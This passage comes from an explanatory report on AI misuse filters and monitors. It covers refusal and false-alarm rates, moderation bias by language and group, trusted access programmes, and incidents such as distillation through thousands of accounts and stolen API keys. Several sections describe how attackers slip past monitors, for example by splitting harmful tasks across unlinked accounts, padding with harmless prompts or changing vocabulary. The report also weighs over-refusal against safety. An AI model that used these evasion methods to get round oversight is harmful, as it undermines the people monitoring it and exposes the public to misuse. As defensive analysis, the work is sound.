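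The filter is difficult to narrow further because research on treatments often involves dangerous material. Manufacturers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that receives only the text can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone imitating one, so Anthropic plans to serve professional biologists through trusted access.

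### Fable 5.1 and later models

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and again restricted the less filtered version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the public version as still having additional safeguards against certain tasks in high-risk, dual-use areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

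Anthropic's help pages from this period describe continuing work to make the filters more precise, so that they block fewer harmless requests. This doesn't have to weaken the protection, because a stricter threshold causes more false alarms only if the classifier stays the same. In the invented example, if retraining lowers the score of a typical debugging question from 0.6 to 0.1, the operator can reduce the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, which makes harmful requests harder to disguise, and still block fewer programmers.

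The same pages are more specific than the launch announcement, which described the filter as detecting requests "related to cybersecurity". They list exploits, malware and attack tooling as examples of what may fall back, and state that Fable 5 and 5.1 can help with routine cybersecurity tasks.

Models that previously served as the fallback now have the same kind of filter. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, distillation and frontier model development, and some flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 instead.

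### Comparing refusal rates

Most of the published rates count different things, so comparing them directly can mislead. Fable 5's launch figure of just under 5% is nearly a hundred times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025.

| Filter or test | Reported rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 0.38% refused | Production traffic |
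| Production design on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% flagged | Production traffic |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | About 0.03% affected (estimate) | Traffic |
| Fable 5's visible filters at launch | Under 5% triggered | Sessions |
| Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index | About 8% fell back | Benchmark tasks |
| Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam | About 35% refused | Benchmark tasks |

A session counts as interrupted if any request in it triggers the filter, so longer sessions are more likely to be interrupted. If flags were independent and every session had 20 requests, a rate of 0.26% per request would interrupt 5% of sessions. With 100 requests, which is plausible for a programming agent, the rate would only need to be 0.05%, the same as on Sonnet 4.5. In practice flags cluster, so the rate per request could be higher for the same share of interrupted sessions.

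Fable 5's policy was also broader. The Sonnet 4.5 filter screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone asks about. Fable 5's filters covered most of biology and chemistry and much security work, which millions of people have ordinary reasons to ask about, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would flag far more traffic under Fable 5's policy. Without the number of requests per session, nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the gap comes from the broader policy and how much from the difference in counting.

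The Sonnet 4.5 trial also blocked nothing, so users had no reason to change their behavior. When a filter does block a question, users may rephrase it, which can add flags, or take their biology questions to a competitor, which removes flags. If the flag rate falls over several months, the filter may have improved, or the people it bothered may have left.

### Who can see the errors

Users of Fable 5 can see many of the filter's false alarms, because the app tells them about each fallback and they know what they meant to ask. Harmful requests that the filter lets through are much harder for them to see, because a person who gets forbidden help has no reason to report it and everyone else sees only their own conversations. Public pressure on a provider therefore comes mostly from people who find the filter too strict, since hardly anyone is in a position to complain that it is too loose.

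After the August update, users could notice that Fable 5 answered more biology questions, and outside testers could count the fallbacks again. But only Anthropic and testers with special access could examine whether the new classifier also missed dangerous requests more often, and the announcement gave no recall figure.

Outsiders can look for misses by attacking the filter, but of the two bounty programmes, only the much smaller private one tested Fable 5 directly. Participants in the public one attacked Opus 4.8, protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. The system card acknowledges that they also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

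Anthropic doesn't know all the misses either. It has to find them by, for example, searching the 30 days of retained traffic for suspicious patterns or waiting for a report like Amazon's. Its figures also reflect only its own policy, customers and fallback model. A provider with a weaker model could reasonably use a much narrower filter, and a provider without a good second model to fall back on would inconvenience its users more with each false alarm.

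## Different users, different errors, and settings that vary by user

Fable 5's filters interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch, yet professional biologists could hardly use the model for their work. To find differences like this, researchers have to sort test items by who wrote them or whom they concern. For each group, they then have to measure both false alarms, which block the person who wrote the text, and misses, which can leave someone else unprotected.

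The most detailed comparisons come from hate-speech moderation. The error rates below don't apply directly to filters against manipulative prompts, which look for different content, but many of those filters use similar classifiers and can make the same kinds of mistakes.

### An audit of commercial moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. Their four test collections were half hateful and half harmless, and they compared results for eight groups that hate speech often targets. One collection, HateXplain, contains short posts by real people, many with explicit insults. Another, ToxiGen, contains machine-written statements, and the hateful ones mostly avoid slurs.

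| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw) | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

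OpenAI's 33.2% miss rate is doubtful, because the accuracy reported beside it implies about 54%. All five services raised more false alarms on the blunt posts and missed more hate in the indirect statements, as one would expect of classifiers that react strongly to particular words.

Error rates for some groups are much higher than the averages. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. It therefore wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless statements, a rate of over 92%, compared with its average of 39% on the whole collection. A different threshold would probably not have helped, because Google's AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing, in a test that mixed statements about this group with a random sample of the rest. OpenAI's was 0.86, so it was possible to tell the hateful statements from the harmless ones.

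Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of single words by replacing a term for a dominant group with one for a marginalised group and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Using "gay" raised the services' hate scores by 0.24 on average, but terms for Latino people often lowered them slightly. OpenAI's service showed the least bias of this kind.

Two of the researchers also read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses to find out what had gone wrong. Dialect accounted for between 1% and 7% of the explanations they recorded for false alarms, depending on the service, and slurs that a group had reclaimed accounted for up to 10%. These are shares of the errors and don't show how often a service flags someone who writes in dialect. They also judged that between 2% and 13% of the false alarms were actually hateful, so the false positive rates in the table are probably somewhat too high.

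*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Sap and others, which found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The training labels were part of the problem. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that information about the writer can reduce false alarms.

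### False alarms and misses across languages

Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems on hate-speech tests that native speakers had written or checked in eleven languages. Each language's test included about 140 hateful statements without slurs, profanity or open insults, and several hundred harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. The table gives results for two of the guard models.

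| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Hateful missed | AUROC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | Hateful missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 0.81 | 63.5% | 4.3% | 0.82 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.77 |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 0.80 | 61.2% | 5.7% | 0.77 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |
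| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 |

The false positive rates are high because the harmless statements were deliberately difficult. These rates differ little between languages, but the miss rates differ greatly. Both guards ranked the statements little better than at random in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, as it often is online. Individual native speakers did far better on the same items, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless items) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

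Even if a filter has the same true error rate in every language, chance will produce a gap between its best and worst measured results. If the true error rate were 10% in each of ten languages and researchers tested 100 items in each, the expected gap would be 9.2 percentage points. Sabadin and colleagues estimated the gap due to chance in their data by shuffling the results between languages. For Qwen3Guard's misses, it was 23.5 points, far below the observed 68.6. For its false alarms, it was 11.6 points, slightly more than the observed 11.2.

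That weakens their conclusion that Arabic suffers both failures under PolyGuard, which they based on its having the highest false positive rate and the second-highest miss rate. PolyGuard's gap in false positive rates was also about what chance would produce. There is strong evidence that Arabic speakers get less protection, but only weak evidence that PolyGuard also wrongly blocks them more often.

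A company that published only false positive rates would give the opposite impression of these results. Hindi speakers would look like the best-treated group, because both guards flagged the fewest harmless statements in Hindi. A keyword list in the same study flagged no harmless Hindi statements, but it also missed every hateful one because it contained Hindi words only in the Devanagari script.

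Averages over languages can mislead in the same way. Suppose 95% of the hateful messages on a service were in English and 5% in Hindi with Latin letters. At the rates in the table, Qwen3Guard would miss 12% of the hateful messages overall but 77% of those in Hindi. An operator who saw only the overall figure might accept it. A better model can widen the gap between languages. From the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version, average AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.81 in the nine better-served languages and from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, but did not change in Hindi.

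These guards were built to judge requests to language models, but Sabadin and colleagues tested them on a different task. The test items in each language also came from a small number of sentence templates. The three researchers work for a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour online, but they didn't test any of its products.

Other recent work supports reporting both errors by language, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does for 17 languages. However, its external test set is largely translated from English, and Sabadin and colleagues object that translations don't read like what people write. A combined score can also hide a difference in false alarms. *Exstill* (2026) reports that the developers' own guard came within one point of a Qwen3Guard model's F1 across tests in six languages, but produced fewer than half as many false alarms on one measure.

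A filter can perform about equally well across languages and still be ineffective. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the guard model ShieldGemma-27B flagged between 3% and 6% of misinformation prompts in each of six languages, missing nearly all of them.

A filter is supposed to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, so its misses matter more in languages where the model also refuses less often. In some languages, both are weaker than in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models' own safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. The gap was much larger in 2023, when translating harmful requests into languages with little training data raised their success rate against one widely used model from under 1% to 79%.

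### Uneven errors by subject

Filters for dangerous subjects raise most of their false alarms against people whose professions involve those subjects. Retraining a filter to block more attacks can add to these false alarms. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), after the company retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

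An improvement to a filter can also help some users much more than others. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 cybersecurity filter interrupted the average Claude Code session about 60% less often than Fable 5's earlier filter, partly because users could now search for software vulnerabilities. Requests for exploits and for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems, still went to an Opus model. A professional penetration tester might therefore notice almost no change, even if a web developer noticed a large one.

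### Repairing the classifier for neglected languages

Before giving different users different settings, an operator can try to make the classifier equally good for all of them. Collecting examples in every language is expensive, so *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages into clusters by similarity and picks one or two well-resourced languages from each. The developers translated safety examples into the 13 chosen languages and trained a small classifier on them, which then has to apply what it learned to the other 87.

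The method saves a lot of labelling, but the Arabic and Hindi results are a reason to test it in each language. PolyGuard's training data included both languages, yet it still ranked statements in them almost at random.

Setting a separate threshold for each language takes even less work, and it can correct for scores that run higher in one language than in another. One toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave a typical harmless statement a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a shared threshold of 0.5 flagged it only in Portuguese. But this classifier also ranked the statements poorly in every language, so new thresholds would have spread its errors more evenly without removing many of them.

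### Trusted access

Some professionals need help that a filter should treat as dangerous. Trusted access lets them get it once the operator has verified their identity.

Anthropic's 2025 report describes an early version of settings that vary by user. The report covers protections for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Users with a legitimate business need could use a model without real-time classifiers restricting its answers. Anthropic vetted these users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information. Anthropic continued to monitor their usage after approval.

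The exemptions also had a security purpose. A legitimate user blocked by the filter has a reason to look for a jailbreak, and may publish it. Anthropic argues that letting such users apply for an exemption reduces this incentive. This is plausible, but the report does not measure the effect.

By 2026 Anthropic had divided trusted access by subject. Vetted users get access to Mythos, the less filtered version of Fable, through one of two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program loosens the cybersecurity filters for defensive work. The Life Sciences Verification Program replaces the biology filter with one designed for professional research and leaves the other filters on. If Anthropic approved a biologist by mistake, the cybersecurity filter would still apply to them, so the mistake would be less dangerous than if they had a general exemption.

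Because the two models are otherwise identical, the difference between their scores shows roughly how much the filters lower Fable's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the newer versions scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. Fable's scores can include tasks that a fallback model completed, so they measure the product that users get.

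A weaker model with looser filters can provide much of the same benefit. In Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. An operator that hesitates to loosen the filters on its best model could therefore start with its second-best. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme did this, starting with Opus and Sonnet models and adding Mythos later.

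#### Who gets in

OpenAI's biology programme is open to fewer kinds of applicant. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, only select institutions with a service agreement can join, and they request an application from their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the system still blocks help with weapons.

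A researcher without a suitable employer has no account representative to ask. Nationality can also be a barrier. In September 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations while it discussed wider access with the US government. An independent security researcher in Nairobi and a small university laboratory in Peru may do harmless and valuable work, but they have the least paperwork to prove it. Reviewers also find such applicants the hardest to tell from impostors, so stricter vetting excludes more of them.

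Scientists at large institutions also had to wait. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes results the company obtained partly with Mythos models. At the time, the company blocked life-science research tasks in its most capable model and had not yet opened an access programme. Fable 5 came out in June, and the first participants in the life-sciences programme had joined by September.

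#### When the wrong person gets in

Vetting filters people instead of messages. Rejecting a researcher is a false alarm, and approving an attacker is a miss. An approved attacker may get every answer until somebody notices, whereas a message that slips past a classifier gets only one.

An attacker can also impersonate a genuine user, most simply by stealing a key. Anthropic's 2025 report describes both routes as unlikely to succeed, citing security requirements for exempt users and searches for leaked keys. But the risk grows with the number of exempt organisations. If 200 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of losing a key in a year, the chance that at least one did would be 87%.

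Confirming a user's profession doesn't establish what they intend. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. A reviewer who checked only their qualifications might have approved them.

Operators therefore have to keep monitoring the people they approve, which conflicts with the confidentiality that hospitals and drug companies need. Anthropic is introducing an alternative to its 30-day retention of Mythos traffic. Under this alternative, the records stay in the customer's cloud storage, where automated monitoring runs on them, and the customer's staff do any human review unless the two sides agree otherwise. This protects trade secrets, but if an attacker works for the customer, the first person to review an alert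 may be the attacker's colleague.

### Settings that each customer chooses

Most operators need a filter that suits a newspaper's comment section or a children's game, not an exemption for weapons research, and commercial moderation services leave much of that choice to them. The services that Hartmann and colleagues audited return scores for several kinds of harmful content. The customer decides what score counts as a violation and what to do about it, such as deleting the post, holding it for a moderator or showing it only to adults.

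The customer can't change the classifier that produces the scores and often knows little about it. Only one of the five providers disclosed what type of model it used. If the scores rise whenever a post mentions gay people, a higher threshold reduces the false alarms on those posts but also lets through more abuse of everyone else.

Thresholds still matter a great deal. On ToxiGen, Perspective ranked statements well (AUROC 0.83), but it missed 75% of the hateful ones while flagging only 1.2% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements and flagged modestly more harmless ones. On HateXplain, Perspective already flagged 42% of the harmless posts, and a lower threshold would have flagged more. No single recommendation from the provider could suit customers with such different texts, so each customer would have to label a sample of its own traffic to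 set a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues ask providers to give better guidance on this. Jigsaw itself advises against leaving the decision entirely to its software.

A seemingly minor setting can have a large effect. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard flagged between 40% and 50% of the difficult harmless statements in ten languages when Sabadin and colleagues counted only its "unsafe" label as a flag, and between 78% and 85% when they also counted "controversial".

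Customer settings also fail when nobody reviews them. Suppose a publisher loosens its violence filter so that an assistant can help edit crime novels. A year later, another team copies the configuration for a homework helper. The filter is working as configured, so nothing alerts the new team. An operator can reduce this risk by giving every loosened setting an owner and an expiry date, though this will occasionally interrupt legitimate work.

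### Stricter settings for minors

Age changes how harmful a text is. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message that asks a 13-year-old not to tell her mother about a chat. It may come from an older brother planning a surprise present or from an unknown adult who wants to isolate her, so a filter needs information about who is writing to whom. If a user is known to be a child, that can likewise justify an assistant's caution about material that would be harmless for an adult.

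An age setting works only as well as the operator's information about age. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors. Software that estimates age from behaviour might identify 90 of them but also mistake 45 of the 900 adults for minors. A third of the people under the stricter setting would then be adults, and ten minors would have the adult setting. Asking for identity documents would correct many of these mistakes, but the operator would have to collect sensitive records from people who only want to use a chatbot, and the check would still miss a child who uses a parent's account.

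In a shared conversation, the operator has to choose one setting for people of different ages. In ChatGPT's group chats, the presence of one minor changed the setting for everyone. This protected the child, but under such a rule the share of restricted groups rises quickly with group size. If 5% of users were minors and joined groups at random, 64% of twenty-person groups would include at least one. Real groups form around friendships and workplaces, so minors would cluster in fewer of them.

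### Rules in the operator's own words

Thresholds and age bands adjust how strictly a filter applies categories that someone else wrote. Guard models that take a policy as input at run time, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, let operators write the categories themselves. A support forum for gay teenagers could permit reclaimed slurs between members but still forbid them as insults. A penetration-testing firm could permit exploits against systems named in a signed contract, provided other software checked that the contract existed.

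Besides the extra computation, the operator needs someone who can write clear rules. A written policy also can't give the guard an ability it lacks. If a guard can hardly distinguish an insult from a quotation in romanised Hindi, a rule permitting quotations will probably not help much.

The larger problem is testing. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that researchers need about 200 items per language to detect an error rate of 20% when the normal rate is 10%. Testing both kinds of error in eleven languages therefore takes about 4,400 items. If 100 customers each write their own policy, the total becomes 440,000 items, and the labels from one policy may be wrong under another. Even a fixed menu with six categories of harm and four levels of strictness for each has 4,096 possible configurations, and nobody will test most of them against an attacker.

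### The case for one strict setting

A provider could avoid all these problems by giving everyone the same strict filter. Its staff would have only one configuration to understand, outside attacks on the filter would test every user's protection, and each repair would reach every customer. Attackers would have no vetting process to deceive, no privileged key to steal and no forgotten exemption to exploit. When settings vary, attackers look for the weakest one they can reach, so a strict filter on the average account gives little protection against someone who can get into an exempt one.

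A single setting for all users also spares the provider from judging whether an employer is respectable or a country trustworthy, and from collecting evidence of anyone's age or profession. A good fallback model can make the filter's mistakes less harmful. These advantages probably justify a single setting for a small class of catastrophic harms, where few users have a legitimate need for the blocked material. The provider can limit exceptions to a handful of institutions and monitor them closely.

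For most other content the argument is much weaker, because no single threshold suits both a cook and a toxicologist. A strict filter also pushes professionals towards competitors or openly available models with fewer safeguards, where the provider can't monitor them.

A stricter setting also does not protect the people the classifier works worst for. Its AUROC for Hindi in Latin letters is 0.54, so a lower threshold would flag harmless statements almost as fast as hateful ones.

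## Incident reports: many accounts, shared documents and shared conversations

Settings that vary by user depend on the operator knowing who is behind each account. In several incidents from 2025 and 2026, the operator did not know, because one organisation controlled thousands of accounts or a thief was using someone else's. In others, an outsider's text reached someone else's assistant. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss all of these incidents, even if it classifies every message correctly by its own rules.

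### Distillation through thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

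The individual prompts could look harmless. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which a bank or a student might also want. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

In an invented example, one in 5,000 ordinary messages follows a particular template. A single message of this kind reveals almost nothing about its sender. If 300 accounts with the same payment card send 10,000 messages in a day, about two should follow the template by chance. If 4,000 do, coincidence is no longer a plausible explanation. A filter that checks messages one at a time can't detect this pattern at any threshold, because honest customers send the same text.

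Anthropic traced the accounts through evidence outside the prompts, including IP addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The companies had bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

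Anthropic responded with classifiers to detect distillation patterns and tools to detect coordination between accounts. It also tightened checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. It shared technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers.

The campaigns continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times February's total for all three companies. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. At the peak, over 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. After Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them as a group, and it can require users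 to verify their identity to keep access.

According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker.

Anthropic is accusing competitors, and it also used its February announcement to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Outsiders can't check the attributions without account records that the company keeps private. US agencies made similar accusations on September 8, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. NSA (2026) announced it as a warning about "industrial-scale" campaigns, and CyberScoop reported that the advisory describes millions of requests routed through different accounts and platforms. The agencies may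 have relied partly on the AI companies' evidence.

### Monitors that remember earlier messages

The obvious response is stateful monitoring, which in its simplest form keeps a history for each user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a user's most recent queries. It worked well against attackers who sent mostly harmful prompts, but an attacker who sent many harmless prompts could push the harmful ones out of the set being checked. A better version kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, however old they were. Both versions rely on the provider being able to trace all of an attacker's queries to one user.

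History also helps within a conversation. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), nine language models monitored for harmful tasks that an attacker had split into parts. Each did better with the whole history than with the latest message alone. AUROC rose by between 0.033 and 0.089, with Gemma 4 going from 0.909 to 0.961. The benchmark took its harmful tasks from the study that first reported this effect, so it is weak evidence that the effect extends to other tasks.

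Connecting messages from different accounts is harder, because the monitor must first identify which ones belong together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as its motivating example. The attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

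Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this automatically. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with earlier requests of similar meaning from any account. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model checks the group's most suspicious requests together and allows or refuses the current one. Most requests never reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

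The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks in harmless records of coding and web tasks. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless traffic compared with attack traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 times as much | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
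| 100 times as much | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 times as much | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |

The stateful monitor caught more campaigns at similar false positive rates, but those rates are high. A 1.5% rate means about 400 refusals among 27,200 harmless conversations. Harmful traffic on a public service is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues found that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

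Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with full access to its internal scores. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter related requests among several groups, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The developers made the monitor compare each request with several related groups and rank the stored evidence by how suspicious it was.

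The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack from different accounts.

### When nothing links the accounts

Attackers can try to remove the payment and network evidence that links their accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied what a provider could still learn from the queries. Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts in weekly samples of WildChat traffic with accounts that worked together on simulated distillation.

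On 17 weeks of traffic not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost no campaigns. When the accounts mixed in ordinary prompts, the best version of the monitor still caught the campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks. The false alarm rate is uncertain because, as Khilar calculates, even 24 weeks without a false alarm would rule out only rates above about 12%.

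Harmless people also act in groups, which limits every such monitor. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems, and one company's software can send similar prompts from several accounts. Khilar proves a bound for the extreme case, in which a harmless group sometimes behaves exactly as the campaign does:

detection rate ≤ α / π

Here *α* is the highest false alarm rate the provider accepts, and *π* is the probability that such a harmless group appears in a given week. If one appears in half of all weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of all weeks, no monitor can detect the campaign more than 2% of the time.

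Khilar simulated harmless users running a standard mathematics test from 3 or 10 accounts. The monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. Real independent testers, like those who measured Fable 5's fallbacks, could set off the same alarm.

A campaign that relays real people's requests might also look exactly like ordinary use. In a case close to this, Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Anthropic detected this, but it had account metadata that Khilar's monitor lacked.

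If the campaign differs even slightly from harmless traffic, the provider can compensate by watching for longer. The best possible test needs about

weeks to detect = ln(1/α) / D

where *D* measures how different the monitor's weekly scores are with and without the campaign. At a 1% false alarm rate the numerator is 4.6, so detection takes about nine weeks if *D* is 0.5 and about 92 if it is 0.05. That may be too slow. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

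The high detection rates also come from small samples in which 14% to 50% of the accounts were colluding. Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms rare when colluding accounts made up 2.5% or less. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would be 0.13% of 18 million users, the lower end of The Register's estimate for Claude.

Query monitoring looks more useful once other evidence has exposed part of a campaign. When Khilar identified 30% of the colluding accounts in advance, the method found 96% to 100% of all the colluding accounts, though this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. Monitoring can also reduce what the attacker gains. Khilar trained small models on the answers each campaign collected. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved these models at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

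*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who build a harmful result from permitted parts. Suppose three new accounts each request one part. They may belong to three strangers or to one attacker who will combine the answers elsewhere. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so any rule it applies will treat the strangers and the attacker alike.

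The researchers tested ten monitoring policies on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. The policies were allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the policies, attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time.

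Brown and colleagues' results are better partly because their harmless traffic was easier to tell apart from attacks. It came from ordinary coding and web work, whereas Sun and colleagues' harmless users wanted the same thing as the attacker. A real service has both kinds of user, so how hard attacks are to spot will depend on the subject.

Grouping requests also introduces a new kind of false alarm. A monitor that wrongly combines three strangers' requests may block one of them because of what the other two asked. Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need evidence or controls beyond the requests, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. Like trusted access, identity checks exclude some honest users.

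### Stolen keys

A business usually connects its software to a model with an API key, a secret code that the provider uses to identify the customer and bill its account. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense. The activity appears in the provider's records under the customer's account, which hides the thief's identity.

Anthropic reports that criminals it links to the ShinyHunters group stole AI keys while breaking into companies. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A separate hacktivist campaign against European political parties and media ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and its traffic blended with the key owners' traffic. The thieves took the keys from customers' systems, and Anthropic found no breach of its own systems. It banned accounts linked to the ShinyHunters affiliates and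 used what it learned to improve detection.

The filter in these cases could not detect that the sender had changed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. The theft shows only when the requests are compared with the owner's normal behaviour. If a hospital's key has handled appointment letters for a year and suddenly starts probing other companies' servers, someone should investigate. Disabling the key stops the thief but also interrupts the hospital's service until the hospital installs a new one.

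### Who keeps the records

A provider has to keep records to make that comparison, but many businesses had chosen their model provider because it offered zero data retention. Under that arrangement, the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule ended this option for Fable 5 in June 2026. The rule did not affect consumer plans because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

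In September, Anthropic announced a replacement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. As with Mythos, customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and their own staff investigate any alerts. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen keys. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and planned to release it broadly later in the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

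OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, about three weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes keeping the records either on systems that the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, customers who want zero data retention with this system must set up their own storage.

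The two products differ in what the provider learns from an alert. OpenAI's staff receive the alert's category and severity and can use these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can appeal by sharing the underlying text. Anthropic's announcement says alerts go directly to the customer but does not explain what happens if the customer ignores one.

Both companies reconcile privacy with pattern detection by letting software, but not the provider's staff, examine the records. The records are kept for as long as the monitoring needs them, so "zero retention" here means only that the provider's staff can't read the stored copy. Neither announcement explains in technical detail how the software reads text that staff cannot, though OpenAI promised a technical paper on its system.

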